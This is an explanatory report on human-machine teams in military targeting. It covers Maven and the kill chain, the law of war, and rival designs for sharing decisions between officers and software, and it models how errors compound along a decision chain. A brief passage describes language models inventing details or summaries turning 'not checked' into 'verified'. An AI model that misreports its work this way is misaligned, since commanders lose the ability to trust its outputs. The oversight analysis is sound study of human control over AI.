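# Human-machine teams in military decision-making: ethical questions and compounding errors

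## What human-machine teams do in military decisions

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to complete a task. Armed forces use such teams to plan campaigns, keep supplies moving, fly drones and choose what to attack. Most of the ethical argument is about choosing what to attack. In a targeting team, the software usually gathers data, ranks what it finds and recommends an action. People review and approve the recommendation, or supervise a machine that acts without approval for each action.

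The machine can be a decision support system or an autonomous weapon system. A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to an identifiable officer, though it can be unclear how much of the decision the officer really made. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. People make their decisions earlier, when they design the weapon, set its limits and switch it on.

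### One decision along the kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine commonly divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The best-known software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the US military. According to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report in Newsmax, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and automatically identifies possible targets, such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles.

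Suppose an enemy missile launcher is under trees near a town. Practice differs between armed forces, but in this example's find step, an image-recognition model searches satellite and drone images and marks shapes that resemble a launcher. An analyst then looks at the marked image and decides whether the shape deserves more attention. If the model doesn't mark the launcher, a person may never see it.

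In the fix step, the team determines what the object is and where it is. Software matches the image with other records, such as a radar return, an intercepted radio signal and a database entry on the site, and produces a coordinate. A person judges whether those records concern the same vehicle and whether the vehicle is military. If the vehicle drives off, the track step begins. Software carries the identification forward from one image to the next, and an officer decides which drone to keep on the vehicle and which of that drone's other tasks to drop.

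Most of the deliberation happens in the target step. Software can place the launcher on a ranked list, match it with available weapons and estimate the damage around it. Staff officers check this work, advisers comment, and a commander approves the strike, refuses it or waits. Under British doctrine, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. The commentary gives the example of a positively identified enemy commander who could be killed within the limits on civilian harm. The legal advice alone does not settle whether to strike, because he is also in secret ceasefire talks, the building he is in stands near a site of great cultural significance, and he is about to leave for an unknown place.

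In the engage step, a crew fires and guidance software steers the munition to the coordinate. Software then compares images from before and after the strike, while an analyst judges whether the launcher is destroyed, who else the strike harmed, and whether to fire again.

The older process, without Maven, also had faults. Soldiers collected and processed data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand. A study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, called this process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors", as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

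Slow handovers at least gave people time to notice a mistake. Engineers call parts of a system tightly coupled when the link between them is so fast or direct that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can intervene. If the launcher's coordinate goes straight from the fix step into the weapon, the chain is tightly coupled at that point. Requiring a second analyst to confirm the coordinate from a new picture first loosens the coupling but slows the chain.

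### What the law requires of the decision

The strike must satisfy three rules of the law of war set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In the example, the staff must have good grounds to believe that the shape under the trees is a launcher and not a fuel lorry. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions applies before and during the strike, and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call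 off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not what they thought.

Software plays a different role under each rule. An image classifier supplies evidence for distinction. A blast estimate helps predict deaths for the proportionality judgment, but there is no common unit for weighing those deaths against military advantage. The duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible. A faster system can make more checks feasible in the same hour, or a headquarters can use the time saved for more strikes.

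### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in a decision by its relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the system needs that person's approval for each action. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop when no one takes any further part after someone starts the system.

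In a concept note that the UK government published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle place decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous. They write that a decision's position can change with the situation, the time available, the data, the technology, law, risk and trust. A single label for a whole weapon or headquarters can therefore mislead. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, suggest asking more exactly from whom a system is autonomous, and to do what. For example, a spacecraft that enters safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that act and perhaps little for anything else.

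An autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or nobody in it. Automated air defences, the familiar example, can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within a narrow envelope and against parameters that people set beforehand, as the War on the Rocks commentary points out. A decision support system keeps a person in the loop by definition, but this means only that a person gives the approval. An officer who approves a list in seconds, with no means of checking it, still counts as in the loop. The commentary also warns of a "triage trap", in which the software's sorting determines which options a commander sees.

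### Why armed forces want such teams

The case for human-machine teams usually starts with the volume of data. Walker and Smeddle write that commanders depend on data from every domain of war, and that it arrives too fast and in too great a quantity for people to absorb in time to decide well. They would give machines the large analytical tasks and leave people the uncertain ones, where experience and intuition count. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) divide the work in much the same way in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from a British and an American research institute. They write that machines do better at tasks that need great volume, precision, speed or repetition, and that people do better where the relationships between things matter. Both publications date from 2024, and the division of work changes as models improve.

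Speed is the reason officials give most often. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven's targeting functions in March 2026 and told the audience that when the work began "it literally took hours to do what you just saw". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of the 18th Airborne Corps's early use of the software, reports that the Army corps worked towards a system that would help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. No commander can examine each decision at that rate, so the goal makes sense only if subordinates or software make most of them.

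Human-machine teams could also do the same work with fewer people and put fewer of them in danger. According to the summary of Probasco's study that accompanies CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024), the corps targeted artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer service members. Robots can clear bombs or scout airspace where a pilot would probably die. But Kaushal and colleagues caution that machines need repair crews and supplies, so an army with fewer operators may not be smaller. They add that an enemy who cannot reach the operators on the battlefield has reason to attack them where they live. They also expect casualties in a total war between two well-equipped sides to be similar to those in wars without such teams.

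Besides these practical reasons, there is a competitive one. Kaushal and colleagues argue that Britain and the United States can no longer count on having better technology than China and must gain their advantage from how well they combine people with machines. The War on the Rocks commentary accepts that militaries must at least match an adversary's capability, but argues that democracies lose an advantage if they remove the oversight on which their alliances and domestic support depend. It proposes using AI for oversight as well, for example as a standing critic that tests each recommended strike against legal, ethical and strategic criteria.

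The National Academies committee does not expect a human-machine team to outperform its members unless people can predict what the AI system will do, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its input and control it in time.

### How far use had gone by late 2026

Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to $1.3 billion. In a letter of 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September.

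Much of that growth came from the war with Iran, which the United States fought as Operation Epic Fury from the end of February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The campaign also included the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

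The War on the Rocks commentary uses the first-day figure to calculate an average of about 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the whole force handles one target at a time. Many cells work in parallel, and staffs can prepare targets before a war begins, so an individual decision may have had far more time than 86 seconds, or less. The totals also omit information needed to judge the quality of the decisions, including how many targets the software nominated, how many of those nominations people rejected, and how many strikes hit something other than what the staff believed was there. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

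US policy pushes towards wider and faster use of AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered that units receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, created a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials must measure deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but the unclassified text includes no requirement to measure mistaken identifications.

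One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, concerns battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent here is an AI program that carries out a series of steps by itself. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. According to the announcement, Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, so on that description it is decision support. But it also gives software a larger share of the work, because the agents now determine which findings become options.

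President Trump followed on 5 June 2026 with an order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to speed up adoption across the military and the intelligence agencies. It keeps commanders at every level accountable and requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct problems. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It also bars companies from being able to disable or secretly alter a system that troops depend on.

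AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the recent dispute behind that clause. Anthropic, whose Claude model runs inside Maven, wanted contract terms barring the model's use in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

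On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law. The name may overstate the autonomy involved, because the command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned systems at scale, and many unmanned aircraft are still flown by remote pilots.

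Other countries are adopting the same approach. Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* (2026) reports that Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026, and that Ukraine's forces and NATO already use the system. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, promised that only Poland would hold the data and encryption keys. He also promised that an authorised person would always decide on action, though AI might help detect threats. Protesters in Warsaw objected, citing data security and dependence on a foreign supplier.

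### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Kaushal and colleagues use "human-machine collaboration" for shared thinking, such as planning and deciding, and "human-machine teaming" for shared action in physical space. An officer working through Maven's ranked list is an example of the first, and a soldier sending a drone into defended airspace is an example of the second. Many writers, including the British ones, use "teaming" for both.

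Kaushal and colleagues define a human-machine team by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. A soldier's rules of engagement limit what a drone does, and the drone's classification of an object changes what the soldier does next. Kaushal and colleagues exclude a howitzer and its crew because the howitzer gives the crew no such feedback. For the same reason, they exclude full autonomy, where people design and start the system but then take no further part.

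Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, rejects the metaphor of the machine as a teammate. In 2021 he asked whether designers can deliver on the image of a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. Walker and Smeddle give his worry some support. They hold that current AI systems do not understand as people do, and they cite research concluding that learning machines can only deceive users into thinking they do.

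The National Academies committee agreed that Shneiderman's arguments have merit but kept the word "team". It defines a team by its members' interdependence in pursuit of a common goal, a definition that could include an AI system but not a rifle, a helmet or a map. The committee notes that military teams have long included animals, and says that calling a machine a teammate does not make it a person's equal in agency, responsibility or authority. It wants designers to aim for the criteria of a good teammate, though it concedes that the systems of the time fell well short of them.

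The two sides are partly answering different questions. The committee asks how researchers should analyse joint work, and interdependence is a sensible test for that. Shneiderman asks how the word "team" affects the people who use the product. The example of the animals does not address his concern, because handlers do not mistake a dog for a colleague who has read the intelligence file. Experiments could test his prediction about users. At least in the committee's functional sense, "team" implies nothing about whether a machine can share the blame.

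### Two meanings of cognitive architecture

People who design human-machine teams often speak of a cognitive architecture, a design for how perception, memory, reasoning and choice are organised and connected. In psychology and computer science the phrase usually means a computer model of a single mind. Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, holds a description of the current situation in working memory, matches if-then rules against it, and selects and applies one operation at a time. When the rules do not settle the choice, it sets up and solves a subproblem, then stores the solution as a new rule. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, connects modules for vision, memory and movement through a central set of rules. Researchers use it to predict how long people will take to do a task and what mistakes they will make.

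The other meaning is a plan for dividing thinking between people and machines, called a joint cognitive architecture. It assigns perception, memory, reasoning and choice to particular members of the team and defines how they exchange information and authority. For the launcher under the trees, it would specify who may change the identification, what evidence is sent with the coordinate to the next team member, and whose objection stops the strike.

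## Proposals for joining human and machine reasoning

Any joint cognitive architecture must specify who perceives the situation, who generates the options, who chooses among them, and what happens when members of the team disagree. Since 2015, researchers and officers have proposed various designs for military use. One matches a weapon already in service and another runs as a computer simulation, but most are still plans or essays. Nearly all give machines more of the perceiving. They differ on when a person should choose, and several contain little about how to handle disagreement.

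### From a forecast to the centaur

In March 2015 the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored a two-day workshop at which participants imagined ground combat in 2050. The workshop's report, *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts et al., 2015), concluded that success in command would depend in part on "an effective hybrid cognitive architecture" that used the strengths of both artificial and human intelligence.

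The workshop did not design a system for joining human and machine reasoning, but it described some of the work involved. Software would filter, check and combine information, decide who should receive it, and direct the sensors. Directing the sensors influences what people perceive before anyone looks at a screen, so an error could enter at that stage without being visible in the picture they see. The participants expected battles to move too fast for people to approve each action. They put people "on the loop" instead, but in a weaker sense than usual, because people could watch but could act only beforehand or afterward. An officer who disagreed with a machine's decision might be too late to stop it. This was a forecast, and the authors cautioned that not all of them agreed with its opinions.

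Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took part in the workshop and published a more definite proposal the next year. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) bases the proposal on a form of chess in which a person and a program play on the same side. Players call such a pair a centaur. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, founded this form of the game a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The program looks for blunders and missed opportunities, while the person manages the strategy, steers the program's search and makes the move.

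Scharre applies this to weapons by separating three roles that a person may play. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs in order to work. As a moral agent, the person judges whether the use of force is appropriate. As a fail-safe, the person can step in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

His example comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a missile at the coordinates headquarters had given for a Serbian radar, and the weapons officer steered it using video from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The tape showed a church, and nobody could positively identify a radar in the footage. The officer had filled all three roles at once, but a guidance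 system could have done the steering and left the other two roles to the crew.

The American C-RAM system, which protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, divides the work this way. Its radars find and track the incoming round, and its software marks a zone around each friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round, checks for friendly aircraft and presses a button to authorise the shot. If the operator disagrees with the software, the gun does not fire.

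This rule protects against a wrongful shot better than against a failure to fire, because the operator never gets to review a round that the radar fails to detect. It also depends on the operator having an independent way to check the software's label. Scharre adds that operators need training and a culture of active participation. C-RAM shows that armed forces can build a centaur, but not how often the operator's check improves the result.

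The chess analogy is weaker than it looks. Scharre concedes in a note that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expects that as computers improve, the same will become true of slower games, until people add nothing at any speed. But a chess program can see the whole board, while targeting software may lack a crucial fact that an officer has just heard. Chess also has no counterpart to the human role of moral agent, so a stronger program cannot make that role unnecessary.

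### Dividing the work of a headquarters

Scharre assigns the final choice to a person. *Command and Control of Mixed Human and Robotic Forces*, an undated George Mason University poster by Hieb, Costa and Fernandes, leaves open who should make it. They model both people and robots as agents with perception, memory, reasoning and goals, and accept that "a machine may control a human" as a result. The poster does not address whether a machine should direct a person, which is also a moral question.

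The framework gives an agent a level of autonomy for each goal it pursues:

level = RD + 2 × RP + 4 × RS

RD stands for recognising from sensor data that a goal demands a response, which the poster compares to a sensor's work. RP stands for producing possible responses, a staff's work, and RS for selecting one, a commander's work. If each term is 1 when the agent has that function and 0 otherwise, every combination has its own number from 0 to 7. Software that spots a missile launcher and ranks ways to attack it, but cannot choose one, is at level 3. A commander who only picks from the list is at level 4, and a machine that does everything is at level 7. The number identifies a combination of functions and does not measure ability, since the commander at level 4 may depend entirely on the software at level 3.

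In the poster's scenario, a force of engineers, drones and ground robots arrives in a small town after an earthquake. The drones find the places that need help, which determines where the engineers go, and both the drones and the engineers control the ground robots. Decision rights granted in advance determine who may choose. The poster gives no rule for a robot that receives contradictory orders from an engineer and a drone.

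The framework also allows a group to count as one agent. This simplifies the software, but it could hide an error. If two drones give different answers about a building and their group passes on only one, the engineers will not know that the answers differed. Hieb and his co-authors planned to test the framework in simulated missions.

In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), Madison, Novoseller and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory propose software that would draft alternative plans, which the Army calls courses of action, while officers guide it. An officer could demonstrate a better approach, correct a proposed action, say which of two plans is better or prohibit an action. The software would learn from these responses and keep what it had learned when the officer moved to another post. Some headquarters staff would take on new jobs, such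 as checking incoming data for enemy deception.

In this design, the software has to learn from officers who disagree. It could give more weight to people with greater expertise or better past input. Madison and colleagues say that learning from conflicting feedback and preserving critical information held by only a minority are unsolved problems. For example, if nine officers approve a route and the tenth knows that the enemy has destroyed a bridge on it, a simple average of their views still favours the route.

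In a later paper, Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) divide the work by task rather than by a fixed list of what people and machines do well. Software might prepare orders and plans with little oversight, while people would keep the critical decisions and the assessments that need judgment. They expect a headquarters organised this way to need fewer people, but recognise that staff who mainly monitor software can lose track of the situation and become unable to intervene.

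Commanders currently detect misunderstandings by having subordinates restate the mission and explain their plans, and they can ask for the reasoning behind a plan. The 2025 paper links a lack of these face-to-face briefings to confusion at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, where an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines. An AI system may restate an order correctly, but this is weaker evidence of what it will do than a subordinate's restatement, because the system's internal workings can be opaque.

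The researchers illustrate their ideas with OpsVision, a hypothetical interface that would display the battlefield in three dimensions. Staff would switch between a mode for individual work and one for joint discussion, and the interface would arrange data as a story to make it easier to follow. The story format could help a tired commander, but it could also make a doubtful identification early in the story look like a settled fact by the end.

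Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years. They describe its effect on human thinking and decisions as unexplored.

### Authority that rises and falls with trust

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) propose changing the machine's authority as the team works, because a fixed division of work may suit the start of an operation but fail later. They call this adjustable autonomy and add layers of monitoring and review. The machine explains its reasoning and uncertainty to the person and receives the person's corrections. Both contribute to each decision, and each proposal comes with reasons and a confidence level.

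The design takes the form of a system dynamics model, in which equations describe how linked quantities rise and fall. It follows the person's expertise, the machine's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust, the machine's authority and the person's workload. Authority changes according to this equation:

rate of change of U = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

U is the machine's authority, T is trust, S is shared awareness, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The three k values set the strength of each influence.

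Maathuis and Cools tested the model on a fictional operation in a coastal city. A cyberattack would disable an enemy air-defence network for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping controls. An officer and an AI system had an hour to judge whether the attack was proportionate. Trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, with k values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 respectively.

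With those numbers, trust adds 0.18 to the rate, shared awareness adds 0.0875 and uncertainty subtracts 0.0875, so authority starts to rise at a rate of 0.18. Even if uncertainty jumped to 1, presumably the top of the scale, authority would still rise slightly, at a rate of 0.0175. Yet the oversight policy in the test requires authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes. Other parts of the model can reduce authority, including a cut when workload gets too high, but this equation would not at the starting values.

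In the simulation, the team's knowledge and trust grew for about 30 minutes, and the balance between military advantage and civilian harm stayed slightly favourable. Trust then collapsed before the oversight mechanism could reduce the machine's authority gradually, and that authority dropped sharply instead. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the mission window, so the attack failed the model's legal test and the team had to delay, abandon or replan it.

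Maathuis and Cools take this as a sign that the model is useful, because it reproduces caution under uncertainty. The score is harder to interpret as a legal judgment. Military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the machine has, so the attack loses value when the officer stops trusting the software. In law, the advantage of disabling an air-defence network depends on the operation, not on the officer's trust in the software. The workload equation also looks wrong as printed. It subtracts a term that grows with the share of work still done by hand, so the officer's calculated workload falls as manual work increases. Readers could miss an error of this kind if the resulting curves look plausible.

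The simulation involved no real officers and no working targeting system. The model also has no rule for cases where an officer is 60 per cent confident of one conclusion and a machine is 80 per cent confident of the opposite. Following the higher number would be unsafe unless both numbers reflected how often the officer and the machine had been right.

### Deciding before the action starts

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that people should exercise control much earlier than final approval. By the time a person gives final approval, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving a narrow set of options. Approving every intermediate step would restore control but give up the speed that makes AI attractive. Their design, called Synthesized Command and Control,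 instead puts the commander's intent into the software before the operation begins, as constraints and weights that apply to everything the software does.

One proposal uses an idea from signal processing. A function A(f) represents the software's behaviour, with its parts sorted by how quickly they change. The slow parts include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, and the fast parts include reactions to local conditions. A second function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part. Applying W to A gives S(f), which represents what the system actually does.

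Engineers normally apply a filter by multiplying strength by weight. A fast reaction with a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 0.25 would contribute 0.2 to the system's behaviour, while a slow objective with the same strength and a weight of 1 would contribute 0.8. The weights can therefore reduce the effect of a sudden reaction that conflicts with the mission, without an officer having to intervene.

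But frequency measures how quickly something changes, and a fast change may be the most important one. If families take shelter in a building ten minutes before a strike, that should override the plan. The weights can change with context, so designers could amplify such information, but only if they had anticipated it and given the software a way to detect it. The mathematics is also unfinished. The text uses S(f) for the system's resulting behaviour, while the caption to the diagram uses it for supervisory constraints. Annett and Giordano say their group is applying fuzzy logic, which would allow control to shift by degrees between person and machine, but they report no test.

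Early encoding also requires people to make judgments before they know the facts. Someone writing the rules for the Kosovo flight could have forbidden attacks on churches, but would still have believed that the coordinates belonged to a radar. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that even a military plan built on perfect information becomes partly outdated at first contact with the enemy, because contact changes the situation the plan described.

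Annett and Giordano's argument contains the reply that someone who gives only the final approval also judges at a bad time, since the software has already made many of the choices that matter. Under their proposal, the weights would respond to changing conditions, and people would stay accountable for the settings as well as for individual decisions. This is a good argument against relying on final approval alone, but it does not show that early rules can replace late judgment, because the weights can respond only to conditions that the system can recognise.

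By August 2026, Annett and Giordano were defending a person's place at the point of decision. They wrote with John Murray, a research intern at the university, about cognitive warfare, the struggle to influence what people think and do. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) starts from the loop described by John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, in which a side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, they argue that a headquarters working at human speed samples the situation only a few times in each loop, so public mood or enemy behaviour may have changed by the time it acts.

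They would let machines observe, orient and act continuously, within limits that people set and supervise. They would keep the decision itself under direct human control, because handing it to a machine would gain speed but lose accountability for the use of force. The two 2026 proposals can work together if a military encodes limits early and keeps the decision with a person, but the first article gives much less weight to the second safeguard.

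Faster sampling alone does not give the person a current picture. If the display updates every second but an officer takes 20 seconds to decide, the officer may be judging a situation that is 20 seconds old unless the system interrupts with important changes. In Boyd's loop, orienting means making sense of what one has observed, so the officer would receive an error in that step as part of the background to the decision. Murray and colleagues present this as a concept and report no trial.

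### Shared cognition and fit

These designs divide thinking into jobs and assign each one. C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College starts from shared cognition, which researchers usually call distributed cognition. On this view, thinking takes place across people, tools and their surroundings, so a headquarters may know more than its members know between them. For example, an analyst may know that a launcher has moved and a logistics officer may know when its fuel will arrive, but only their shared map shows where the launcher and the fuel will meet. A headquarters can reach a false conclusion even when each person has handled the available information correctly.

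Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, gives the example of enemy armoured vehicles in a valley, spaced too far apart for a normal defence and arranged too irregularly for an attack. Software flags the pattern as unusual. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences, and direct the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. The software also compares the pattern with earlier reports and updates its analysis as new data arrives.

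Pfaff recommends judging a human-machine team by its "cognitive fit" with its environment. The team has representational fit if it detects the relevant facts and presents them intelligibly. It has inferential fit if its explanations are plausible and suit the context. It has adaptive fit if those explanations lead to timely decisions and feedback improves the next ones. Commanders would assess all three repeatedly to check whether the team's understanding still matched events.

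Pfaff thinks this is necessary because accuracy is a limited standard. An analyst can check whether an object is a tank, but nobody can check in advance whether an enemy general will retreat, and a sensible plan may fail while a bad one succeeds by luck. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, disagreement between a person and a machine is a reason to collect more evidence and revise the explanation. That works when there is time, but if the deadline arrives first, the commander has to choose.

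Fit could also be too generous a standard for targeting. Pfaff compares a successful team to a predator, which only needs to catch enough prey to survive. An army could kill many people by mistake and still adapt and win. Whether a building is a barracks or a clinic is a puzzle, and Pfaff accepts reliability as a reasonable standard for such puzzles. But a team may treat an unanswered factual question as a mystery and settle for a plausible story. Pfaff proposes ways to measure fit and applies the idea to Next Generation Command and Control, a system for which the Army announced a prototype award in 2025. He offers his framework as a guide to design and evaluation, but it still needs a trial to test whether teams with better fit make fewer errors.

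### The designs compared

| Design | Who perceives | Who generates options | Who chooses | How the team settles disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (Scharre) | Machine tracks, person verifies | Mostly the machine | Person | Without the person's approval, no shot |
| Mixed forces (Hieb and colleagues) | Any agent with that function | Any agent with that function | Any agent with that right | Decision rights granted beforehand |
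| AI-assisted command (Madison and colleagues) | Machines process data, people interpret it | Machines draft, staff revise | People, for critical decisions | Commander decides; learning from conflicting advice remains unsolved |
| Co-learning (Maathuis and Cools) | Both | Both | Both, with changing machine authority | Exchange of reasons and confidence, with no tie-break |
| Synthesized Command and Control (Breaking Defense) | Machines | Machines, within encoded limits | Machines, within encoded limits | Weights that people set beforehand |
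| Matched tempo (Murray and colleagues) | Machines, under supervision | Not specified | Person | The person's decision prevails |
| Cognitive fit (Pfaff) | Machines assemble, people interpret | Both, as rival explanations | Commander | More evidence, then the commander's judgment |

### Ninety seconds with an ambiguous contact

The difference between a late human choice and an early one is clearest under a deadline. Suppose a warship's radar detects an object descending towards the ship near a civilian air route. The object transmits no identification, and its speed fits either a cruise missile or a small jet. The crew has 90 seconds to decide whether to fire. The software estimates a 70 per cent probability that the object is a missile. The object is in fact a business jet that has lost electrical power, and after 50 seconds an air traffic controller reports this by voice radio.

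After ten seconds, the software in a centaur design recommends firing and waits for the watch officer's approval. She asks a colleague to contact air traffic control, hears the report and refuses the shot. Scharre thinks people add nothing to a chess program when they have only slightly less time than her ninety seconds, but she doesn't need to calculate better than the software because she has information it lacks. Without the report, she would have had only the radar track and the software's label. If the software had attached another object's history to the jet, studying the same track for longer would not have revealed the mistake. If the object had been a missile, her delay could have led to the loss of the ship.

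Under Synthesized Command and Control, the commander, a lawyer and the engineers made the important choice the previous evening. They agreed that the software should warn any unidentified object, wait as long as possible, and fire if the probability of a missile was still above 60 per cent. The software sends the warning within seconds and turns the ship for a better radar view. The estimate stays at 70 per cent, so the software fires at the deadline. The controller's report has no effect because nobody gave the software a way to receive it. Even if the estimate is well calibrated, three in ten objects rated at 70 per cent are not missiles, and the software would fire on those too.

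Annett and Giordano could answer that good weights would account for the air route. The team might have set the threshold there at 90 per cent, and the jet would then have survived. But the same threshold would let through a missile that flew along the route and scored 70 per cent. Setting the threshold in advance lets the commander and the lawyer weigh these risks calmly, but they are judging a class of objects without knowing anything about this jet.

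A combined design could let the software warn and manoeuvre under the encoded rules but leave the decision to fire to the officer. Someone would still have to decide beforehand whether the ship should fire or hold its fire if she does not answer within 90 seconds.

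## How a small error grows along a chain of decisions

The warship's crew could have shot down the business jet even if no one had made a mistake during the 90 seconds. If the software had earlier attached another object's history to the jet, both the software's estimate and the officer's judgment would have been based on that false history. A kill chain is vulnerable to such errors because each step relies on the previous step's output, often without the evidence behind it.

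The first error is often ordinary. A database may still list a building as a barracks after the soldiers have left, a fault also reported in accounts of the strike on the school in Minab. An image model may mistake a fuel lorry for a missile launcher. A large language model, software that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, may add a detail that no sensor recorded. A summary may leave out the qualifications, so that "possible launcher, seen once through cloud" reaches the commander as "launcher".

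Lost qualifications are hard to catch because a computer can confirm that a summary arrived intact, but not that it still means what the analyst meant. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn about summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". Ambiguous messages cause similar trouble. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that tells another to "set the counter" without saying which counter or what value. A person might ask, but a language model may invent the missing details. Messages between software and people can go wrong in the same way.

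### The chance that a chain contains an error

Suppose a chain has n steps and each step goes wrong with probability p. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. One step then succeeds with probability 1 − p, two steps both succeed with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n steps succeed with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

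With a 2% error rate per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The other 33% of runs contain at least one error. Even at 99% reliability per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Now add a check after each step that catches a share d of the errors, and assume that the team corrects every error it catches. The error rate per step drops to p(1 − d), and the share of runs that still contain an error is

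1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If the check catches 80% of errors, the rate per step falls to 0.4% and 8% of runs contain an error. If it catches only 20%, the rate per step is 1.6% and 28% of runs contain an error. A headquarters with the weaker check can truthfully report that somebody reviewed every step, but its runs are almost as likely to contain an error as they would be with no review.

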